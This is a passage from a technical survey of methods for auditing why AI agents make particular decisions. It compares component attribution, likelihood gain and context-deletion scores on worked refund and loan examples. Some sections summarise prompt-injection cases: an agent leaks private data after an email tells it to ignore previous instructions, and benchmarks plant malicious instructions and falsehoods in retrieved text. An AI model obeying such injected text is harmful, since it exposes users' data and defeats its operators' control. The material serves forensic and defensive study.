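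Asadpour and Wong-Lin got useful results from very hard choices and 100-millisecond windows, but did not find the same connections with easier choices or longer windows. Around the moment of decision, their analysis found an influence from the right sensory unit to the right motor unit on correct trials but not on errors, although the wiring was the same in both. Merging the results from correct and incorrect trials recovered most of the wiring, but it also produced some spurious connections, mainly where one unit affected another indirectly, and missed some real ones between units that were barely active.

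An auditor who studied only a model's refusals could similarly miss connections that matter when the model approves. The study's network had only six units and was not a standard deep network.

### Random inputs in place of natural ones

Confounding disappears if the researcher sets the activations. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, force every unit in a layer to take random values, chosen uniformly and independently, and measure how much information reaches the next layer:

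EI = I(L<sub>1</sub> ; L<sub>2</sub>) when do(L<sub>1</sub> = uniform noise)

Effective information is the information that a second layer contains about uniform noise injected into the first. Any such information must be an effect of the first layer. The measure resembles Ay and Polani's information flow, but it uses uniform noise instead of the values that the first layer usually takes.

One of their results shows that a large weight doesn't always mean a strong influence. Many networks use a sigmoid function, which squeezes a unit's output into the range from 0 to 1. The effective information between two such units is highest at a weight of about 2.72. If the weight is much larger, the second unit's output is nearly always close to 1, so changes in the first unit rarely affect it.

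Uniform noise makes the measure independent of any data set. This suits Marrow and colleagues, who want to understand how networks handle unfamiliar inputs, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose a unit fires only when both a coin toss and a gate are 1, and in real use the gate is 1 in one case out of 1,000. The two inputs together then transmit about 0.006 bits to the unit. Under uniform noise, the gate is 1 half the time, and the effective information is 0.81 bits. The larger figure correctly shows what the unit can do, but it gives almost no information about how often the unit does it in real decisions.

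The measure also requires a lot of computation. Marrow and colleagues used networks with at most 25 inputs and hidden layers of five or six units, and shrank the MNIST images to 5 × 5 pixels to make the calculation feasible. They used 10 million noise samples and warned that wider layers may need many more.

### Attention heads that are active together

Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, treated these 1,024 heads like brain regions and measured which ones tend to be active together. Attention heads read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position to which every component adds its output. They measured a head's activity at each token by the length of the vector it adds to the stream, then correlated the activity of every pair of heads over about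 50,000 tokens of varied text.

All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which can drive their activity in common. To reduce this effect, Li and colleagues predicted each head's activity with a regression on the length of the residual-stream vector at the same token. They subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left. Some fMRI researchers similarly remove the average signal of the whole brain.

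The correction can remove only part of the shared input, because it uses one number per token while each head takes 4,096 as input. In two smaller models that the paper compares, heads in the same layer were still strongly correlated after the correction. Li and colleagues attribute this correlation to the shared stream.

Before collecting any data from Llama, they wrote down three hypotheses based on a known feature of its design. Its heads come in groups of four that share some of their weights. The results were:

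| Prediction for heads in the same group | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More similar incoming connections, judged from the weights | Similarity higher by 0.024 to 0.053 | 0 with shuffled groups |
| More strongly correlated activity | Average correlation 0.360 | 0.176 between groups in the same layer |
| More often in the same cluster | 79.5% in their group's main cluster | 68.5% with shuffled clusters |

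All the tests passed a strict significance threshold, although the shared weights make part of the first result inevitable. The correlations therefore reflect how the model is built. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot affect each other while the model reads a fixed text, so the correlations are not evidence of influence. The average correlation of 0.360 must come from shared weights and shared input.

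Correlated activity also had little relation to the possible routes between layers. Li and colleagues used the weights to estimate how strongly each head could affect each later one. The correlation between this estimate and the activity measure was only 0.17 in the earliest third of the layers and 0.01 in the last third.

In GPT-2 Small, an older model with 144 heads, they compared their clusters with 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified by intervention. These heads have seven different roles in helping the model finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Between 81% and 85% of the 26 were in the main cluster for their role, compared with 70% in a copy of the model with random weights. This score ignores the other 118 heads, so it does not show that anyone could have found the 26 without the earlier list.

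Li and colleagues claim only to generate hypotheses. They say their correlations cannot distinguish direct interactions from shared influences, and they leave interventions to later work.

### Removing groups of heads

Xu (2026) intervened on similar clusters of attention heads in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on any single token in each of 2,000 inputs, and clustered heads that tended to do so on the same inputs. Xu then set the outputs of one cluster to zero (ablation) and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size.

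In each of two models with about a billion weights, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, Xu tested one cluster on artificial text and one on natural text. Removing any of the four clusters did more damage than removing the random sets of heads, though only weakly for one. Removing ten heads from OLMo reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token of natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. Xu chose which clusters to test using existing labels of what the heads do, so the clusters were not identified from the activity data alone.

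The fifth test used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selection of specialised sub-networks. On natural text, clustering found almost nothing until Xu grouped the inputs by their route through these sub-networks. One group then gave a signal 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random groupings. But when Xu removed the resulting cluster of 22 heads, the model's predictions improved. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.65 on the inputs where Xu had found the cluster and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. Xu concludes that the 22 heads mostly added noise. Their shared activity was statistically real, so an analyst who had not tried removing them would have reported a working circuit.

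The choice of outcome measure also affects which heads appear important. Removing nine heads from Pythia raised its loss on natural text by only 0.05 but reduced its accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%. An auditor who tracked only average loss could have dismissed these heads as unimportant.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proposed groups of heads without recording any activity. The map uses the weights to score how well the directions in which one component writes to the residual stream match those that another reads:

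C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the writer's weight matrix, R is the reader's, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader cannot pick up anything the writer adds, and it cannot exceed 1. Wang scored every possible pair in GPT-2 Small, kept the unusually strong links between heads, and used them to divide the heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

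To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model can predict only by copying from the first block. Replacing the output of each of the 30 heads with its average value removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on the repeated block. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. Removing only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8% of the advantage, so the other 25 must contain some backup for them. Each of those 25 heads has little effect by itself, so an auditor who removed heads one at a time would have missed the backup.

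The ablation is much stronger evidence than anything in *Transformer Connectomics*, but it tests only one ability. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not establish what the other four do. The map shows which routes the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them on a given input. Wang, Xu, and Li and colleagues used different models and scores, so their results do not show whether it is better to choose groups to test by their weights or by their activity.

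### From ranking components to explaining one decision

All these studies judge components by their average effects across many inputs, which can hide a rare cause, as in the earlier example of the planted instruction. A head that raises a loan model's probability of refusal by 0.9 in five of 1,000 applications would rank far below one that raises it by 0.1 in 900, even if the first head caused those five refusals. None of the studies tested whether changing the highest-ranked component would have reversed a particular decision.

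Identifying an attention head also does not show which piece of context it responded to. M-information flow comes closest to showing this, because M can stand for whether an email is present. An auditor could add the email to a random half of many runs, which rules out confounding, and trace where information about it goes. To find out whether the decision depended on the units with high flow, the auditor would still need to overwrite their activations, a method called activation patching.

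A ranking may not save much work when an auditor is testing single components. With about 1,000 reruns, an auditor can remove each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B in turn and see which removals change the decision. But the model has more than 500,000 pairs of heads, and far more groups of three or more, so an auditor looking for redundancy or synergy needs a way to choose which groups to test. Wang's community shows that a good shortlist can reveal a group whose importance single removals would understate.

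## Scoring how each new piece of context raises the decision's probability

An auditor who can run the model can also score the pieces of context directly, without ranking the model's components. The auditor shows the model the record one piece at a time and measures the probability of the actual decision after each piece. A piece's likelihood gain is how much it raises that probability.

### Revealing the record piece by piece

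Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply this idea to agents in four steps:

1. Split the trajectory before the decision into pieces in order, such as a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a passage of the agent's reasoning.
2. Give the model the first piece alone, followed by the text of the action that the agent actually took, and add up the log-probabilities of that text's tokens.
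3. Do the same with the first two pieces, then the first three, until the model has the whole context.
4. Subtract each total from the next one.

For a decision d and pieces c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>,

gain of c<sub>i</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> p(d | c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>i</sub>) − log<sub>2</sub> p(d | c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>i−1</sub>)

With base-2 logarithms, the gain is in bits, and a gain of one bit means the decision's probability doubled. A piece that made the decision less likely has a negative gain. The model only scores existing text, so nothing is sampled and each step needs only one pass.

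Suppose the memory comes first in version 1 of the refund agent, where either item is enough. It raises the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.80, so its gain is log<sub>2</sub>(0.80/0.05) = 4.00 bits. The email then raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90, a gain of 0.17 bits. The gains add up to log<sub>2</sub>(0.90/0.05) = 4.17 bits because the intermediate probability, 0.80, cancels. The likelihood gains of the pieces therefore always add up to the whole rise in log probability.

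The method can mislead an auditor because it scores the exact text of the action, including details that have little to do with the decision. Suppose the refund command contains a six-digit order number. Before the model reads that number, it has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. The message containing the number therefore gets a gain of about 20 bits, five times the memory's, although it only determined which order to refund. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. An airline agent cancels a reservation because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but it copies the reservation number from the customer's request. The paper concludes that an attribution method must take into account which aspect of the action the auditor is asking about. An auditor who wants the reason for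 a refund should score the choice between refund and no refund, and leave out the order number.

### The link to directed information

Each gain, written as the logarithm of a ratio, has the same form as a single pointwise term of directed information, with the decision as Y's current value, the new piece as X, and the pieces revealed earlier as what is already known. Bai's sum for one run adds similar fractions over the output tokens, while likelihood gain adds over the pieces of the input for one decision.

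Likelihood gain and directed information have different denominators. Likelihood gain uses the probability the model gives the decision after a shorter prompt, while directed information averages over all the values X could have taken.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose half of the customers whose records contain the memory also send the email. In version 2, where a refund needs both, the average probability of a refund given the memory is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.425. The email's pointwise information is then log<sub>2</sub>(0.80/0.425), or 0.91 bits, while its likelihood gain is log<sub>2</sub>(0.80/0.05), or 4.00 bits. If every such customer sent the email, its information would be zero, because the email would be predictable from the memory, but its gain would still be 4.00 bits. The gain is more useful in an audit because it measures this email's effect regardless of how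 many other customers send one.

The two figures would agree if a model's prediction from a shortened prompt always equalled the average of its predictions over possible continuations of the text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) calls this kind of condition the martingale property and treats it as a requirement for any system that learns from the examples in its prompt by Bayesian reasoning. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the condition to a series of answers the model itself generates and shows that a model that meets it settles on a stable final belief.

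Both papers deal with repeated items of one kind, where the next item should follow the same distribution as later ones. An agent's trajectory lacks this property. If the prompt stops before the customer has written anything, the model estimates the probability that a refund command comes next, not the probability of a refund by the end of the conversation. Those probabilities would differ even for a perfect predictor.

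### Withholding text as an intervention

An auditor who shortens a prompt is intervening on the model's input, so the confounders that distort statistics over logs have no effect. In the loan example, the debt-advice document looked influential in the log. If the auditor reveals the missed payments first and then the document, the probability of refusal stays at 0.70 when the document is added, so the document correctly gets a gain of zero.

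The result may be different if the document comes first. Without the missed payments in the prompt, the model may infer from the document that the applicant has debts. The document would then get a positive gain, even though it makes no difference once the payment record is present. That gain would reflect a real effect on the prompt without the payment record, but the model never had to make a decision from that prompt.

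Likelihood gain therefore avoids confounding, but it often measures something slightly different from what the auditor wants to know. It compares the actual context with the same context without that piece only for the last piece, while deletion scores make this comparison for every piece.

### Order dependence

The table gives the gains in bits for both versions of the refund agent and both reading orders.

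| Version | Read first | Memory's gain | Email's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: either is enough | Memory | 4.00 | 0.17 |
| 1: either is enough | Email | 0.17 | 4.00 |
| 2: both needed | Memory | 0 | 4.00 |
| 2: both needed | Email | 4.00 | 0 |

The memory and the email have identical effects in each version, so their scores differ only because of their order. The first piece gets nearly all the credit when either is enough for the decision, and the last gets all of it when the decision needs both.

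A gain of zero is therefore not evidence that a piece was irrelevant. An agent that ignored the memory and gave refunds based on the email alone would also produce gains of 0 for the memory and 4.00 for the email. In version 2, the refund depended on the memory, so an auditor who ruled the memory out because its gain was zero would be wrong.

Qian and colleagues defend the chronological order by arguing that attribution for agents must respect the sequence of tool calls, memory updates and reasoning. This is reasonable where one piece led to another, as when a search query determines which documents the agent reads. But the memory did not lead to the email, and the model had both in its context when it decided. Their order may also reflect only how the software arranges the context. If an update placed stored memories below incoming emails, the scores in version 1 would swap, even if the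 agent behaved exactly as before.

The order does matter if the agent had already committed before the second piece arrived, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, but the auditor can't tell from the gains alone whether it had. For a few suspicious pieces, the auditor can also compute the gains in the opposite order. Shapley values extend this by averaging each piece's gain over every order.

### Tests on agents

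Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight trajectories produced by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They designed seven themselves and took one from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Three cases involve memory and five involve tools. In one, a financial assistant with instructions to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The message with the largest gain was the user's earlier report of ignoring the assistant's advice, buying an expensive laptop and earning $800 with it. In another, an agent leaks private data after reading an email that contains a command to ignore its previous instructions. The tool result containing that email had the largest gain.

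These examples are plausible, but they are the only evidence in the paper for likelihood gain itself. The numerical test concerns a second stage, which looks for the most important sentences within a high-scoring piece. For each sentence it adds two quantities:

drop = log p(d | context up to this piece) − log p(d | the same context without the sentence)

hold = log p(d | the sentence alone) − log p(d | context up to this piece)

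The first measures whether the decision needed the sentence, and the second measures whether the sentence was enough by itself. Adding them cancels the probability under the full context, so the sum compares the decision's probability given only the sentence with its probability given everything except the sentence. If the memory and the email were two sentences in one piece of context and nothing else affected the refund, each would score log(0.80/0.80) = 0 in version 1 and log(0.05/0.05) = 0 in version 2. The score can therefore miss both redundancy and synergy when two sentences matter equally.

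To test the sentence scores, Qian and colleagues had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only those that all five marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these in 0.94 of cases, a measure called Hit@1. Leave-one-out, which uses only the drop in the action's probability when a sentence is removed, scored 0.81. These figures match 15/16 and 13/16 after rounding, so the difference may be two cases out of 16. Both methods scored 1.00 when a match anywhere in the top five sentences counted.

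Agreement with human labels shows that a method picks out sentences people find convincing, which is useful when a reader has to check an explanation, but not that those sentences changed the decision. The annotators read a finished trajectory and judged what caused the outcome, a practice Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to. If an odd piece of formatting had swayed the model, a method that correctly identified it would score lower. Requiring five people to agree also favours the most obvious sentences, so the test is a poor measure of how well a method finds subtle causes.

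Larger benchmarks give less encouraging results. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model and human review to label one primary cause in each of 1,351 trajectories. Likelihood gain ranked that cause first in 37% of the trajectories they scored. The rate was 62% for actions that followed the user's task, 34% for unsafe actions and 15% for refusals. Leave-one-out reached only 37% on actions that followed the task, but about 60% on two of the three sets of unsafe actions.

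One likely explanation is that likelihood gain tends to be higher for pieces that make the action possible at all. A user's request often does this, and is often the labelled cause of an ordinary action. A malicious instruction inside a tool result usually arrives later, when the context already shows which tools the model has and what form its commands take. This bias would be a serious weakness for audits, which are more likely to concern unsafe actions than routine ones.

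Liu and colleagues tested PrefixDelta, which appears to be the same kind of score, on 1,041 audit questions about the actions of GPT-4.1 agents. Because outsiders cannot see GPT-4.1's internals, they computed the scores with three small open models of two to three billion parameters. With these models, PrefixDelta ranked the labelled source first for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of the questions respectively, compared with 45%, 34% and 32% for leave-one-out. With the third model, PrefixDelta still ranked the source among the top three for 42% of the questions. This could happen if one piece, such as the opening instructions, nearly always ranked first.

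This test was hard for both methods because neither received the auditor's question, so each had to give the same ranking for every question about an action. The small models' probabilities may also differ from those of the model that acted. As in Qian and colleagues' test, the labels record what reviewers judged to be the source. Chen and colleagues also insist on one primary cause, so their labels cannot record redundant causes.

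### Two related measures

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to measure influence between people. Its measure, semantic transfer entropy, compares how well the model predicts one speaker's next message with and without the other speaker's earlier messages. In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, it was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction.

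The calculation resembles likelihood gain, but here the language model predicts messages it did not write. Hiding the persuader's words changes the model's forecast but does not affect what the persuadee would have said. Goodall and colleagues accept that a causal reading needs the same assumptions as Granger causality, including the absence of hidden confounders. The measure also did not predict who donated. Part of the asymmetry may arise because an answer is easier to predict once one knows the question.

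They also found that the method of withholding text can change the result. In the conversations, they left the hidden messages in place and blocked the next message's attention to them. This keeps every token in its original position, but information can still leak through other messages that attended to the hidden ones. In a separate experiment on student essays, they measured the synergy between two premises that supported a claim. Deleting a premise gave an average synergy of +0.32 bits per token, whereas blocking attention to it gave −0.09, and the two methods gave opposite signs in 59% of cases. An auditor should therefore report how they withheld the text.

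Dubnov (2026), in *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, applies a similar comparison to a simulated four-limbed walker. One small neural network predicts a limb's next action from the limb's own situation, and another also receives the messages sent to that limb. The difference between their log-probabilities for the action, averaged over new data, is the gain in bits per action. When one limb failed and central control dropped out, messages from the other limbs had a gain of 2.28 bits, compared with 0.20 for a design in which each limb sensed only itself. The 2.28-bit gain varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.32.

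Messages between limbs did not show the same stable advantage in predicting the walker's later tracking error. Dubnov suggests that its later movements, redundancy and context can hide a message's effect on an action. For the same reason, it is better in an audit to score the payment order itself than the company's losses a month later. Dubnov stresses that the gain is not exact directed information, and that researchers should pair it with interventions on the messages.

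### The model's own earlier text

Suppose again that the memory leads the refund agent to write that this customer should get a refund. A refund command may be unlikely right after the memory, because the agent usually reasons first. The command becomes likely only when the auditor adds the reasoning to the context, so the reasoning gets most of the gain in probability, even though the memory prompted that reasoning.

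In two of Qian and colleagues' cases, the piece with the largest gain was the agent's own earlier output. A delivery agent moved a parcel from the front door to the garage after a user reported heavy rain. The largest gain came from the memory step in which the agent recorded the rain, not from the user's report. A fitness coach recommended gentle exercise because of a knee injury, and the largest gain came from the coach's earlier reply about the injury.

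*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that such scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the quantity being explained, what stays fixed, which output is being examined, how the model generates text, and which parts of the input can receive credit. Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" to mean treating credit given to the model's own text as an answer to a question about the prompt. For example, someone investigating a false statement in a summary may see that most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part.

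Nguyen measured how credit is divided among tokens by having OLMoE answer 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. The scoring method, integrated gradients, adds up the model's sensitivity to each input token as the input changes gradually from a blank to its real value. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, the system prompt 10% and chat-formatting tokens the remaining 36%. When Nguyen held the model's own text fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original. The percentages come from short answers and one scoring method, so they may be quite different for an agent that writes pages of reasoning.

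Scoring a token's probability instead of its log-probability also changed the ranking, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. Likelihood gain is sensitive to the same choice. If one piece raises a decision's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and the next raises it from 0.10 to 0.90, their gains are 3.3 and 3.2 bits, so the first ranks higher. But the probability rises by 0.09 and then 0.80, which makes the second piece far more important by that measure. An auditor who wants to know what made the decision likely should report both the gain in bits and the rise in probability.

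One way to credit the prompt for its full effect is to treat the reasoning and the action together as the output, and give credit only to text from outside the model. The score then includes the memory's effect on the reasoning as well as its direct effect on the action. However, it also includes the effect on the exact wording of the reasoning, which can outweigh the decision in the score, just as the order number can.

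*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) instead traces influence back through the generated text. Its method, CAGE, starts with any technique that scores how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1 for each generated sentence. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the decision back to the prompt and adds up the products.

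Suppose the refund agent's reasoning depended 0.9 on the memory and 0.1 on the email, and the refund depended 0.8 on the reasoning and 0.1 each on the memory and the email. The memory and the email have equal direct influence on the refund, but CAGE also counts their influence through the reasoning. It gives the memory 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the email 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores, using five scoring techniques on Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and checked how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%, but even its best result covered only 64% of the relevant sentences on average. In another, they removed prompt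 sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output's probability fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, although some margins were tiny.

The second test is stronger evidence for an audit than human labels because it checks the scores against changes in the model's behaviour. But CAGE's simplifications matter when someone is accountable for a single decision. It discards any influence against the decision, so the scores would not show that a policy had discouraged a refund. Because it sums separate influences, it cannot represent two pieces of context that have an effect only together. And because the shares always add up to 1, CAGE attributes the whole decision to the prompt even if the agent would have given the refund anyway, or if random sampling led its reasoning there. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not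 a direct reading of the model's computation. To check the memory's score of 0.82, an auditor could remove the memory, replay the agent from that point and have it generate its reasoning again.

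## Removing parts of the context and measuring the change

Each deletion score starts from the full context, so it does not depend on the reading order, as likelihood gain does. Deletion scores work badly when either of two pieces could have produced the decision alone, so several methods delete combinations of pieces.

### Deleting one piece at a time

For a decision d, a context C and a piece c,

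deletion score of c = log<sub>2</sub> p(d | C) − log<sub>2</sub> p(d | C without c)

Leave-one-out computes this score for every piece, so a context with n pieces needs n + 1 model runs, one with the full context and one for each deletion.

In version 1 of the refund agent, where either the email or the memory is enough for a refund, deleting the email lowers the probability of a refund from 0.90 to 0.80. Its deletion score is log<sub>2</sub>(0.90/0.80), or 0.17 bits, and the memory's score is the same. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.05, which scores 4.17 bits. An auditor who tried only single deletions would conclude that neither item mattered much. In version 2, where the refund needs both items, deleting either one lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.05, so each scores 4 bits. These scores add up to 8 bits, twice the effect of deleting both.

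Long contexts make leave-one-out slow. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed it up with four shortcuts:

- Caching: the software stores the model's internal results for the text before the deleted piece and reuses them. This made the method about 1.6 times faster without changing the scores, apart from rounding.
- Hierarchical deletion: the auditor deletes whole paragraphs, keeps the few with the highest scores, joins them into a shorter context and deletes single sentences from that.
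- Proxy model: a smaller model from the same family scores the large model's response.
- Pruning: the smaller model selects the most promising pieces, and the large model rescores only those.

For example, testing 100 sentences in ten paragraphs one at a time normally takes 101 runs. If the auditor keeps two paragraphs, hierarchical deletion takes 11 runs on the full context and 21 on a context one-fifth as long. Combining shortcuts made the method more than 300 times faster in question-answering tests. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter target. A proxy is still a different model, so an auditor should rescore the leading candidates with the model that made the decision.

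Hierarchical deletion can reveal or hide redundancy. If the memory and the email were in the same paragraph, deleting that paragraph would give 4.17 bits, far more than the sum of their separate scores. If they were in different paragraphs, deleting either one alone would give 0.17 bits, and the auditor might discard both.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a piece's average contribution over every order in which the pieces could be added. If v(S) is the log-probability of the decision when only the pieces in S are present, the value of piece c is

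φ(c) = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with c) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, and |S| is the number of pieces in it. With two pieces there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of a piece's two likelihood gains. In the refund example, the memory and the email always have equal scores:

| Version | Bits added when alone | Deletion score | Shapley value | Total for both items |
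|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: either is enough | 4.00 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 4.17 |
| 2: both needed | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The Shapley values are nearly the same in the two versions, even though the versions call for different conclusions. This can mislead an auditor who reads the values as shares of responsibility, which is easy to do because they always add up to the total. In version 1, the auditor should report that either item was nearly enough by itself, and that blocking only the email would probably not have prevented the refund. In version 2, the auditor should report that the refund depended on both items, and that removing either would have cut its probability to 0.05. Both reports should include all four probabilities, because a single score per item cannot replace them. Testing every combination is practical for a few suspicious pieces, since five pieces have only 32 combinations.

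Twenty pieces of context have more than a million combinations, so researchers usually estimate Shapley values by removing the pieces in a sample of random orders. Each order takes about one run per piece, so 20 orders of 200 pieces need about 4,000 runs.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rerunning the model with parts of the context removed by computing exact Shapley values for a simpler predictor. It stores each context token with a list of numbers representing the text before it. To explain a token in the response, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar and takes a vote among them on whether that token comes next. A context token gets credit if adding its entry shifts the vote towards the actual response. The method improved accuracy at attributing single tokens by 11–23% on two benchmarks.

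These scores are exact only for the voting system. Computing them doesn't involve removing anything from the language model's prompt, so a context token can help the vote even if deleting it would not affect the model's response. A similar problem arises when researchers perturb a surrogate brain instead of the real one.

### Deleting many pieces at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate all the scores together from a small number of runs:

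1. Delete each sentence with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Run the model on what is left and compute the probability p of the original response.
3. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and repeat with new random deletions.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

One method uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This suits contexts in which only a few sentences matter, and in one example 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

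A linear fit assumes that the effects of the sentences add up. If we fit all four combinations in the refund example without the LASSO penalty, the memory and the email each get a weight of 2.57 in version 1 and 2.17 in version 2. As with Shapley values, the weights alone hardly distinguish the versions. But in version 2, the fitted equation predicts a refund probability of 0.58 with both items present, and the true probability is 0.80. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest testing the equation on deletions that were not used to fit it. An auditor should always do this and treat a poor fit as a sign of redundancy or synergy.

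*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) chooses the deletions less randomly. It uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks among options with uncertain rewards and learns from the results. The algorithm estimates each sentence's weight and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. In each round it draws a plausible set of weights, keeps only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, runs the model and updates the estimates.

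Pan and colleagues tested their method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 40 runs per question, deleting the three sentences the method ranked highest lowered the average log-probability of a response token by 0.676. The fall was 0.614 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, and 0.591 for ContextCite. With 100 runs, SHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.704 to 0.693. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that methods that explore more widely may give better results when the number of runs is not a constraint. It usually isn't in an audit of one disputed decision, where a few thousand runs are feasible.

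The differences between these methods are small enough to depend on how researchers implement them. For instance, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite did better than SHAP, especially with few runs.

### Searching long contexts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) narrows down a long context by repeated halving. To find the five most important texts, it splits the context into eight groups, scores each group as a unit, and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It then halves those groups, scores the halves, and keeps the top five again, continuing until each group contains one text. For 200 texts, it scores at most 58 groups. With 20 random orders per round, computing the Shapley scores takes about 1,200 runs, compared with 4,000 if every text were scored separately.

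Two adjustments make important texts easier to find. The method averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions, because a text that works only in combination contributes nothing in many orders. It also computes a deletion score, which it doubles, and a score for each text alone, then uses the highest of the three. With these adjustments, the memory and the email would both get high scores in both versions of the refund agent. This helps identify texts that may have caused the decision, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and an auditor can't tell from them whether the decision needed one item or both.

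*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores texts by the model's attention weights. The method feeds the model the context followed by its response. For each context token, it averages the attention from the response's tokens across all layers and heads. A text's score is the average of its five highest token values. When several texts support the same response, attention spreads across them and each one's score falls. To reduce this effect, the method repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, and averages the results.

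Both papers tested their methods on contexts with planted causes. In one test, the researchers inserted a malicious instruction five times into documents averaging 11,000 words, then divided the documents into 100-word texts. In the other, the model answered a question using 50 retrieved texts, including false ones written to produce a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on the MuSiQue and Natural Questions datasets, the table shows what share of each method's top five texts the attacker planted and how many seconds the method took per response.

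| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | Planted falsehoods | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2 | 0.87 | 1 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 22 | 0.96 | 9 |

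Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason as in version 1 of the refund agent. Any one planted text was generally enough, so deleting just one changed little. Scoring each text alone did well for the same reason, but it failed when the attack needed two texts together, finding only 14% of the texts in the instruction attack and 36% in the falsehood attack. TracLLM found 95% and 91% in the same test, and AttnTrace found 98% and 99% in a similar one. An auditor who doesn't know whether the causes are redundant or work together shouldn't rely on either simple method alone.

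AttnTrace has the best results in the table, but its scores don't measure how much each text affected the response. It deletes texts to concentrate attention, without checking whether deleting them makes the response less likely. Attention weights also don't show whether a text made the response more or less likely, so a policy that discouraged a refund could receive as much attention as an email demanding one. Results may also vary between models. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging attention weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite on a Llama model but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

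An auditor can use AttnTrace to make a shortlist and then delete the listed texts together. In the TracLLM experiments with three instructions planted in each MuSiQue document, removing the five texts that TracLLM ranked highest reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%. If the decision stays the same after such a removal, the auditor can search the remaining context for further causes. Wang and colleagues did this with ten planted instructions and needed 2.11 searches on average.

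### Testing the scores

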